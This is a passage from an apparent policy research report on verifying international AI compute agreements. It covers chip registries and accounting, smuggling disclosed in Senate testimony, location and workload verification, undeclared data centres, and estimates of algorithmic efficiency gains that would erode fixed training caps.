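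This is a problem for Belfield's and O'Keefe's plans, which enforce their other rules by controlling who gets chips. States might agree on how to supervise cloud companies and test models, but refuse to let an authority allocate chips. However, the study looks at what encourages states to cooperate, and a rule can be necessary even if it is hard to agree on. If losing access to chips is the only effective penalty for breaking the rules, states may ignore an authority that can't impose it.

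### National rules, mutual recognition and open models

Most opponents would start with national law. Kratsios favours rules for particular uses and industries, which would let a medical regulator deal with medical AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want several regulators, ideally competing with each other, so that one regulator's mistake does not affect everything. Neither approach would stop a company from training a dangerous model in a country with weak rules, unless other countries had some way to respond.

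Mutual recognition would connect these national systems. Each country would accept safety checks from others whose standards were good enough, so companies would not have to repeat tests. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose a more formal version, in which an international body certifies whole jurisdictions against minimum standards, much as existing bodies do for civil aviation, shipping and financial crime. States could refuse to export specialised hardware to places without a certificate. The plan starts to resemble Belfield's authority if it includes that penalty, but without any penalty companies could look for the most lenient regulator whose approval other countries accepted.

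Competition law could deal with companies that use their control of chips or models to shut out rivals. But it can't make a government grant an export licence, so it would do little for a country that the United States or China had decided to exclude.

Open-weight models would help such a country more and make it harder for any company, government or authority to monopolise access. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting them cautiously for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops in a more dangerous direction. A change of course could affect only models not yet released.

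## Can chips be counted and their use checked?

A cap on training and a chip agreement would both fail if states could hide chips or lie about how they used them. The authority would therefore have to count AI chips as factories made them, look for undeclared chips, and check what the declared ones were computing. Counting needs little new technology, but checking what chips compute needs a good deal, much of it still at the research stage.

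### Keeping the accounts

The basic method comes from nuclear inspection. A nuclear facility sends the IAEA an itemised list of its nuclear material, and the agency compares the list with earlier ones and with what its inspectors find, as Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. The same sum works for chips:

chips expected now = chips at the last count + chips received − chips sent away − chips destroyed

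Suppose a country has 500,000 registered chips at the start of a year. It imports 200,000, sends 30,000 abroad and destroys 20,000, so it should end the year with 650,000. If inspectors count 646,000, then 4,000 are missing. At half their peak speed, 4,000 H100s would take about three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training.

Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material because they can be counted exactly. Nuclear material can be a powder, a gas or a solution, and measuring it in these forms always involves some error. A gap in the accounts for chips means either a mistake in the records or a missing chip.

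The authority could count new chips by comparing each company's records with those of the next company in the supply chain, starting at the factory. The factory prints many processors on each silicon wafer, discards the faulty ones and sends the rest to a packaging plant, which attaches the high-bandwidth memory. The records would cover wafers, working processors, memory deliveries, finished chips and sales.

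Memory is probably the most useful cross-check, because three companies make nearly all of it and each chip design uses a fixed number of stacks of it. If a design uses eight stacks and a packaging plant receives 8 million, the plant should produce about a million chips. If it reports only 970,000, inspectors would ask to see the spoiled chips or the unused memory. Scrap is the weak point in these accounts, because someone has to confirm that parts written off as faulty no longer exist.

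To hide chip production today, a company would have to falsify records that can be checked against those of its suppliers and customers in other countries. This check would be much weaker in a country that made its own processors and memory and packaged them at home, as China is trying to do.

The chip registry would track each chip after it leaves the packaging plant. Each entry would list the chip's identity number, type, owner and location. The seller and the buyer would both report every transfer, such as one from Nvidia to a server assembler, so a missing report would show where tracking failed.

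*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by how ready they are. It classes a chip registry as near-term, meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made chips at the 14-nanometre level or better, so there are few factories to watch. Giving each chip an identity that nobody can forge is harder. Tiny random variations in the silicon could serve as a fingerprint, but the security of this technique needs more study.

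### How accurate the count must be

Epoch AI's figures suggest that the industry will sell about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026. It had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and that total will reach 50 million if it grows 2.5-fold in a year. Google's sales in the third quarter of 2026 point to a similar or slightly higher number for the year. If Google still had about 22% of the market, the whole industry sold about 9 million in those three months.

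If 1% of a year's 30 million chips went missing, the missing chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour. Both the table and the MIRI draft assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their peak speed.

| Share of one year's chips missing | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300,000 | 56 minutes | 3.9 days |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 9.4 hours | 39 days |
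| 0.01% | 3,000 | 3.9 days | 13 months |
| 0.001% | 300 | 39 days | 11 years |

The largest clusters would be slower in practice, but the table shows how much the result depends on which limit is used. If a registry lost track of one chip in 10,000, a state that collected all the lost chips would need more than a year to reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only four days to reach the MIRI limit. Detecting one hidden cluster just above the draft's 16-chip limit would require a registry accurate to better than one chip in a million. Missing chips also add up from year to year.

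*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by RAND researchers, suggests that inspectors check the locations and owners of random samples of chips, rather than every chip, from manufacture to destruction. If 1% of registered chips were missing, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If one in 10,000 were missing, the sample would have to be about 30,000 for the same chance. Sampling from the registry can't reveal chips that were never registered.

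Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that 4 to 8 million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet in use, presumably because they were in warehouses, on ships or in half-finished data centres. Without a registry, an outsider cannot tell a stolen chip from one waiting for a power connection.

A first count could use very simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to ensure that none leave. Inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them.

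### What smuggling has shown

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The company had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting the chips to China. Nvidia's staff later visited Megaspeed's data centres and got the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

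Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules but could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain. He said the company was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from news reports. So the largest maker of AI chips does not know where all its chips are. When a customer seemed reluctant to show its hardware, Nvidia's main remedy was to refuse further sales. An authority would need the right to inspect the hardware and would have to treat a refusal as a violation.

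The size of the smuggling trade is uncertain. Vietnam Star mentions US Justice Department investigations into alleged smuggling rings that moved more than $160 million of Nvidia chips to China, a figure that covers only the shipments investigators found. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 5,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days.

Estimates of China's total compute give a rough upper limit on the number of smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's estimate, which includes smuggled and rented chips, is about seven percentage points higher than Epoch AI's, which is based on ownership. The gap was about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Legal rental could account for much of it, and the two estimates use different methods, so the number of smuggled chips may be far lower.

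A chip can be where the registry says it is and still be rented to someone the rules exclude. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The authority would therefore need cloud companies to check who their customers are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such identity checks as near-term. One company can do them easily, but a customer it turns away can go to another, so the companies would have to share information.

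### Proving where a chip is

A chip can help to prove its location. A server in a known place sends it a coded message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives four milliseconds after the server sent the message, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, and replies to several servers narrow the area further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

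This method could show that a chip was not in China, but it could not reliably distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in the Malaysian city next door. It also works only if the key stays secret, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before rival states can rely on it.

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, and its records are used in audits by BIS, the US export control agency, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

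That is probably no more than about 2% of the Nvidia hardware in use. Smugglers also have no reason to install the software, so it mainly helps honest customers show that they are following the rules. It would be much more informative if it were required on every chip, because a chip that failed to report would then be a warning sign.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory for exports of advanced chips. It would require some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion, which could be a location signal, a company's own statement or an inspection.

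The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, though Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account easier to believe.

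A House committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. Lawmakers are now negotiating over whether to include it in the annual defence bill, and they expect a final text in December. Scott endorsed a group of chip measures for the defence bill on the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out two weaknesses in the committee's version. It allows up to a year before the requirement takes effect, and it describes inspections only as "periodic". A site that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare, so visits need to be random or at very short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors also use random or short-notice visits.

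The bill also covers only exported chips, which leaves out those in the United States, where nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is located. China would hardly accept an authority that tracked chips in China but not those in the United States. Chinese officials have already warned Nvidia against building tracking features or hidden "backdoors" into its products, according to Vietnam Star.

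Nvidia opposed remote off-switches in August 2025 because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A location check does not require the ability to turn a chip off. States might accept such a check more readily if their own engineers could examine the design and confirm that it did nothing but check location.

### Finding data centres that nobody has declared

The authority would also have to look for unregistered sites. Large ones are hard to hide because of their buildings, cooling equipment and power supply. The table combines Colossus 2's power use per H100-equivalent with the judgements of Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft.

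| H100-equivalents at one site | Approximate power | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 85 megawatts | high |
| 10,000 | 8.5 megawatts | fairly high |
| 1,000 | 850 kilowatts | uncertain |
| 100 | 85 kilowatts | low |

The top of the table is well supported, since Epoch AI could monitor Huawei's Horinger site, which is almost as large, by satellite. A government could also use infrared images, which show waste heat, and records from electricity companies, builders and equipment suppliers. But Epoch's satellite survey misses more than half of the world's AI compute, even though most owners are not trying to hide it. Epoch is a small research group, and its limited resources may explain part of that gap.

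Images alone are weaker evidence for a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, because many ordinary factories and data centres also draw 8 or 9 megawatts. The authority could still be fairly confident if it had reliable power and construction records, but a government that broke the rules might not provide them. It would be much less confident at around 1,000, because a site of that size could fit inside an ordinary commercial building. The same computing will also need less electricity as chips become more efficient.

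A model that matters under a strict treaty can be trained on a small power supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives figures for BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, more than half the MIRI limit. Its training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts.

Power use also does not show what a site is for, because climate simulations and molecular modelling draw heavy, steady power too. No published study has measured how often a search based on power use would raise a false alarm.

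Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and searches for suspicious sites as supplements to other checks, because a determined state could probably evade them. Evasion would still be risky, since unusual building work involves more contractors and officials who might talk. Inspectors can also examine the plans of declared data centres and visit during construction to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

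Developers may not need one large site. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. The size of any one building will matter less if this method can keep up with the most advanced models, which is unclear.

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory rather than hunting for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, and a data centre without AI chips is no threat. Satellite images and tips would then serve mainly to justify a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request. A state might not allow one at a military base.

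### Inspecting the work

The same chip can run a chatbot, forecast the weather or train a forbidden model, so knowing where it is isn't enough to tell how it is being used. Workload verification means checking what kind of computation a set of chips is performing, if possible without exposing the owner's secrets.

Under the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, developers would confidentially declare how they used their chips, including the training code, the data and the resulting model. Inspectors would then check whether the developer did the declared work, whether that work obeyed the rules, and whether the chips did anything else. They would also need to confirm that there were no hidden chips. A developer could cheat by defeating any one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as the weakest of them.

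On-site inspection is the most mature method. Inspectors can count chips, compare them with the registry, examine the wiring, interview staff and install tamper-evident cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates inspection as usable now, but it takes a lot of people and can't cover a site continuously. Inspectors also can't tell what program is running by looking at a rack of chips.

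Cloud companies' billing records help to check how chips are used, because they already show which chips a customer rented, for how long and how the chips were connected. But the records do not cover companies that run their own hardware, and a customer can spread its work over several providers.

Software can also infer the type of work from power use, network traffic and how hard the processors are working. In tests, such software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. At a site running 10,000 jobs a week, it could still misclassify about 500 of them. Researchers have not systematically tested these programs against operators who try to disguise their work.

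### Measuring power and network traffic

Inspectors can use sensors to check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. They estimate a site's total computing from its power use, then subtract the computing needed for the declared jobs. If much is left over, or the declared jobs seem strangely slow, the chips may have been doing undeclared work.

How well this works depends on the threshold. A site with a million H100-equivalents, about the size of OpenAI's in Abilene, performs roughly 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 30 days at half its peak speed. A hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 4% of that, which good measurements might reveal. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be 0.04%, almost certainly too little to notice. Baker and colleagues expect these methods to work best where a small amount of undeclared computing would not be a serious concern, so the methods suit Belfield's threshold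 much better than the MIRI draft's.

Network taps, which record a random sample of the data passing between chips, would give more detail. Inspectors could compare this traffic with what the declared work should produce. The owner would worry about spying and the inspectors about tampering, so both would need to examine a simple, shared design. Full coverage might take one device per chip, which would mean millions in total, and the most thorough taps would require changes to the hardware next to the chips. Using fewer devices would be cheaper but make the checks less precise.

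Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the network's speed instead of recording its traffic. During training, chips have to share corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of corrections takes 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, whereas a long written answer takes a few kilobytes. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. The group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run.

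Limiting connection speed is attractive because inspectors would not need to see any code. Its main weakness is that training methods are changing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual connection speed, so a limit that works today might have to become much tighter.

### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used between them. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training steps from the earlier copy and check whether the result was close to the later copy.

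If a developer has lied about 50 of a run's 1,000 intervals, repeating 60 intervals chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false one. This would take 6% of the original computing. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could do it in about a week.

The developer would not want to hand its model to a rival government, and the inspectors would not trust results from the developer's own machines. Baker and colleagues therefore propose a small data centre that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and protect the chips, while the developer's side would control what information left the building. Neither government would have to trust the other's hardware or staff completely. Nobody has yet built such a centre for an international agreement.

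Repeating the work can confirm that a declared run took place, but not that the same chips did nothing else, so inspectors would still need sensors or network taps. Researchers also need better tests for forged training records.

### Security features on the chips

The most direct evidence of how chips are used would come from the chips themselves. A feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which could then keep a signed record of each job. Confidential computing also lets one party test another's model without seeing its parameters. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

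Chips such as the H100 have these features, but their designers meant them to protect cloud customers from each other, not to restrain a government that owns the chips. Confidential computing on the H100 also does not cover jobs that use several chips, and the largest training runs use many thousands.

Baker and colleagues doubt that the present or next generation of AI chips will be secure enough. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in comparable security features from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with a software update, but others are permanent. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

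A separate processor in a sealed case could monitor the AI chip instead, much like the supervisor processor that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. Scher and Thiergart thought in late 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing hardware. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed the approach as needing research, so the estimate now looks too optimistic.

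Security may not need to be perfect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that interference should leave traces that inspectors can find, and should cost companies and criminals more than obeying the rules. A state with an advanced laboratory might defeat the protection on a few chips, but repeating this on thousands, one by one, would be impractical. Interference in the design or at the factory is more worrying because it could affect every chip of that type. This is another reason a country with its own supply chain would be harder to monitor.

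### Relying on people

Three of the six methods in Baker and colleagues' study depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The other three are security features on chips, network taps, and power sensors combined with re-running. The methods that depend on people need little new technology, so an authority could start with them. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. If a forbidden project needed a similar number of people, any one of them could report it.

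A government could still limit a secret project to a small, closely watched group. Such a project may also need fewer people as AI does more of the research and programming. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, which an AI authority would probably depend on too. States with weaker agencies would have to trust evidence from states with stronger ones.

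### Lessons from nuclear inspection

Krawec compares AI governance with 24 verification tools that the IAEA uses. Many of the agency's tools measure nuclear material and have no direct equivalent for chips, which do not give off a distinctive kind of radiation. Others rely on reports, records and public information, and these transfer more easily. Krawec discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Feasibility |
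|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | a shared collection of news, research, patents, company announcements and chip shipments | high |
| Voluntary reporting | companies publish their compute use, incidents and safety test results | medium |
| Physical inventory | a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | low |

The IAEA's database collects new material twice a day, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day keeping it in order. Researchers could set up an AI version without any government's permission. Voluntary reporting depends on the companies' goodwill, though the threat of legislation might encourage them to report. The inventory gets the lowest rating because it needs an authority that can demand it.

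These ratings show how soon a tool could be introduced, but are a poor guide to how much it would prove. A public database would miss most of what a state tried to hide. The inventory would be far more useful, since the chip accounts depend on it. Data centre operators could easily produce one, so the obstacle is political.

The IAEA's strength is that it compares what states declare with what its inspectors find and what others report. Krawec recommends the same cross-checking for AI. Because a single mismatch is often ambiguous, this would help with honest mistakes as well as fraud. If the registry, the power records and a whistleblower all indicated that the same chips were missing, the authority would have a much stronger case.

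### What is ready, and when the rest might be

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the methods a treaty needs most are also the least mature. Its ratings for the main ones are:

| Readiness in April 2026 | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | on-site inspection; cloud companies' records; rough power monitoring; recognising AI training at cooperative sites |
| Needs engineering | chip registry; location checks by signal delay; identity checks on cloud customers; limits on connections between clusters |
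| Needs research | counting operations on the chip; re-running samples as proof of training; sealed monitoring processors |
| Speculative | training runs that start only when several governments each enter a cryptographic key |

Physical access can replace some of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart think states could verify many agreements fairly soon if they admitted inspectors and accepted more intrusion than they would like. Better technology would let them reveal less, which might make an agreement easier to sign.

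The best checks would be features inside the chips, but these could take years to arrive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that chips with these features would take another four years to become widespread. If the companies started now, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China might have closed its gap in high-bandwidth memory, so the present suppliers might no longer be able to insist on the features.

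## Can gains in algorithmic efficiency be measured and overseen?

Even if the authority could account for every chip, its limits on training would restrain developers less each year, because they keep learning to get the same capability from less compute. The authority could lower the limits to match, but it would have to know how fast efficiency is improving, and estimates range from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 60 per year. It could also try to slow efficiency research, as the MIRI draft proposes, but it would then need a way to check that researchers had stopped.

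### How researchers estimate the rate

Researchers estimate the yearly gain in efficiency in three ways.

Some researchers fit a trend to real models. They choose a score, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measure how quickly the compute falls. This measures catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a capability that some model already has. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, did this for models released between 2023 and 2025, using an index that averages ten common tests. The median across the score levels was a 16-fold fall per year. An average weighted by Scher's own judgement was 57-fold, which the title rounds up to 60.

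Others fit a single equation to many models at once, relating capability to training compute and release date. Epoch AI's review lists three such estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency: a factor of 3 from Ho and colleagues in 2024, 3 from Whitfill and colleagues in 2025, and 6 from a second study by Ho and colleagues, also in 2025.

A few researchers run experiments that compare models trained with old and new methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated a gain of about 2.1 times a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined the published training recipes of successive years with the public datasets of those years and found a gain of 1.57 times a year.

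| Estimate | Method | Years covered | Yearly gain | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | small experiments | 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | see below |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | statistical model | 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | statistical model | – | 3 | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | statistical model | – | 6 | 2–50 |
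| Scher, median | lines through models | 2023–2025 | 16 | – |
| Scher, weighted average | lines through models | 2023–2025 | 57 | – |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times for gains in algorithmic efficiency. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI's reviewer estimates about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Even Scher expects about 20 rather than 60, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

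### Why the answers differ

One reason is poor data. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so each of Scher's lines passes through only a handful of models. The line for scores of 45 and above implies that efficiency grows 30,000-fold a year, while the line for 50 and above implies 2.1-fold. The first line starts with Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's AI company that used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released a model in the same score band that had probably used far less, and it is implausible that methods improved that much in a week.

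A critic argued that Grok 3 and one other very large model explained most of the result. When Scher removed both and reran the analysis, the weighted average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still doubted the method. The median is the better of Scher's two figures.

Epoch AI's reviewer, who worked on the best known of the statistical models, concedes that it assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the most chips also have better or worse methods than the rest, the model's estimate of the effect of compute will include some of the effect of methods, or the reverse.

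The studies also measure different things. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's lines also include gains from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Post-training has improved a great deal since 2023. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models gained about as much from these improvements as they would have from ten times more training compute.

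Catch-up progress also includes distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Distillation raises the measured rate of progress because the estimate counts the small model's compute but not the larger model's. The measured rate is also higher because recent models use more compute for each answer, and because their developers may have trained them with the popular tests in mind.

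Whether the authority should worry about distillation depends on the rule it enforces. Belfield's threshold lets the leading companies keep building better models, so there will always be a stronger teacher model to copy, and the authority should track the catch-up rate. A cap like the MIRI draft's is meant to stop anyone from reaching capabilities that no model has yet. Distillation helps much less with that, because a student model can't normally surpass its teacher's capabilities. The lower estimates, from about 2 to 6, are therefore a better guide to how fast a worldwide cap would erode.

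### Cheaper to use is not the same as cheaper to train

News reports often cite the falling price of AI as a measure of progress. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the price of completing a test by multiplying the price per unit of text by the amount of text models needed. Between April 2024 and October 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. It fell by a factor of about 31 per year for the highest scores on a test of graduate-level science, and by a factor of 1.7 for the lowest.

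Some of this comes from competition and cheaper chips. To remove those effects, the study looked only at open-weight models, which any cloud company can offer, and divided the result by the fall in hardware prices. This left an efficiency gain of about 3 times a year. That matches the best-known estimate for training, but partly by coincidence, since the two figures measure different costs.

The costs of training and running a model can even move in opposite directions. Patel and Han note that developers train leading models on up to 100 times as much data as would be efficient for training alone, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. A company that does this uses more training compute and charges its customers less. An authority that lowered its training limits in line with prices would therefore be using the wrong measure. Prices are more useful for judging how many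 people could afford to run a dangerous model that already exists.

### Does efficiency depend on scale?

Most estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with pre-training. They replaced the components of a small modern Transformer one at a time with older versions, then measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they should have made the modern model 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, the design that preceded the Transformer, but the measured figure was 7.9.

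They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Part of the loss is unavoidable, and the rest falls as compute rises:

avoidable loss = A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that depend on the method. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster as compute grows, and its advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The advantage was 7.9 times at a modest accuracy and 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives an advantage of several hundred times.

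The full calculation for 2012 to 2023 has three parts:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else included | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes depend on scale. Together they contribute about 1,300 times, or 3.1 of the total's 3.5 powers of ten, which is where the figure of 88% comes from. On this account, a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20 times in the whole period, less than it gained from better hardware. (Large developers therefore profit more from the same discoveries than small ones.)

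The main objection is that the largest experiments used around 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusion depends on extending the lines ten-thousandfold. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860 times. Over eleven years, that is a range of only 1.8 to 2.6 times a year. The share attributed to scale is more robust than the total, since an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' work gave almost the same share with a total of 6,930 times.

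Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments used a single dataset, so they don't measure improvements in data. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that these improvements account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han's experiments support this. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost any data.

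Another criticism is that scale may matter even more than Gundlach and colleagues think. They count the mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20 times, both growing with compute.

The evidence is good enough to reject a single rate of efficiency gains for everyone. It is much weaker on post-training, the source of many recent gains. Forethought, a research organisation, suspects that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, also works better at scale, but says no study has shown this conclusively.

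### What happens to a fixed limit

If efficiency rises by a factor of r each year, a capability that needs C FLOP today will need C ÷ rᵗ after t years. The table applies this formula to the MIRI draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100-equivalents would initially need two years to reach that threshold.

| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 16 H100-equivalents |
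|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 × 10²³ | 3 months |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.4 days |
| 10 times | 10²¹ | 18 hours |
| 60 times | about 5 × 10¹⁸ | 5 minutes |

If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year or more, then after three years the training run would be too small even to need the authority's approval. If it grows sixtyfold a year, a single H100 could by then do the run in under an hour and a half, and no system of chip inspection could prevent that. The same arithmetic applies to Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which Belfield expects governments to raise over time. Raising it makes sense only if a capability becomes less dangerous once the leading companies have moved past it.

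The bottom rows are probably too pessimistic for a worldwide cap, because rates this high are hard to believe over long periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a gain of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Epoch AI's reviewer doubts this because the two designs are so similar.

A cap would also remove one cause of past efficiency gains, the growth in compute. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of that slower gain, about 1.9 times a year, came from the Transformer. In the current version of the results, the other methods discovered since 2017 together multiplied efficiency by 2.6 in six years, or about 17% a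 year, though this leaves out data.

Forethought concludes that a cap on training would last longer than the MIRI draft assumes, which weakens the case for banning research. By contrast, it concludes that research would be hard to hold back under plans that let compute grow. One such plan, *AI 2040*, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. With that much compute, researchers would notice a good idea even if they had only tried a clumsy version of it.

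The forecasts could also be too optimistic. Progress has come in jumps, and an average over quiet years is little help in predicting when the next advance as large as the Transformer will arrive. Developers could run short of good text, or AI-written text could replace it. If a treaty fixed one rate in advance, that rate would very likely be wrong, which supports Hooker's complaint about fixed thresholds. It would be better to measure the rate every year and adjust the limit.

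### What the authority could collect

Companies already have the most useful figures on algorithmic efficiency. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for tracking how AI changes AI research. One is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given test score. The paper rates this measure's feasibility as moderate to high, because companies can calculate it partly from existing training runs and tests. A precise figure might require training extra models that the company would never sell.

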